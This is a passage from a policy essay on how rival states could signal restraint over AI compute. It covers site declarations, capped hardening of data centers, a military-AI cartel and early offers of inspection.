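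Declaring sites is easier. Each country could publish the location, power capacity and general purpose of every large data center, and the other could check much of this by satellite. The declarations would not show what the chips were calculating, but an undeclared site would immediately look suspicious. Declarations would also give an attacker a list of targets, though a major power probably already knows where the largest sites are.

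A state could also protect the services it relies on while leaving its largest training sites exposed. The highly secure data centers that RAND recommends for national security and emergency response would run finished models. A country that put only data centers like these underground could keep essential services working after an attack without protecting a bid for monopoly. This resembles the old distinction between shielding missile silos and shielding cities.

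The distinction would be less clear inside the building, because the same chips can often run models or train them. Running many copies of an AI researcher could also be part of a monopoly bid. A limit on the size of protected sites would help with both problems. Suppose a country hardens 5 percent of its compute. A training run that takes 100 days on all of the country's chips would take at least 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, on the protected ones. The same 5 percent might be enough for hospitals, power grids and military communications. As with the ABM Treaty's limit on interceptors, the two countries would have to agree on a number and revise it as chips and algorithms improved.

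Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a kind of cartel to make military AI look different from civilian AI, perhaps through separate hardware, watermarks or particular safety procedures. Governments could give companies a reason to join by paying more for approved systems or shutting other companies out of valuable markets. This would help a rival recognize military systems. But a bid for monopoly could begin in a commercial laboratory, so the scheme would also need some check on the largest training runs.

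Mazarr recommends promises not to attack, but these are the easiest signals to make and to break. Jervis points out that leaders can't bind their successors, and that a satisfied country may become dissatisfied later. A promise is more believable if the country making it also accepts inspections or limits on its protected compute.

All of these signals could be more effective if a country sends them early. If it announces its plans and offers inspections before it starts digging, its rival can learn the site's purpose while an attack would still work. If it waits until the bunker is almost finished, the rival has to decide quickly whether to attack and has little reason to trust such a late offer.
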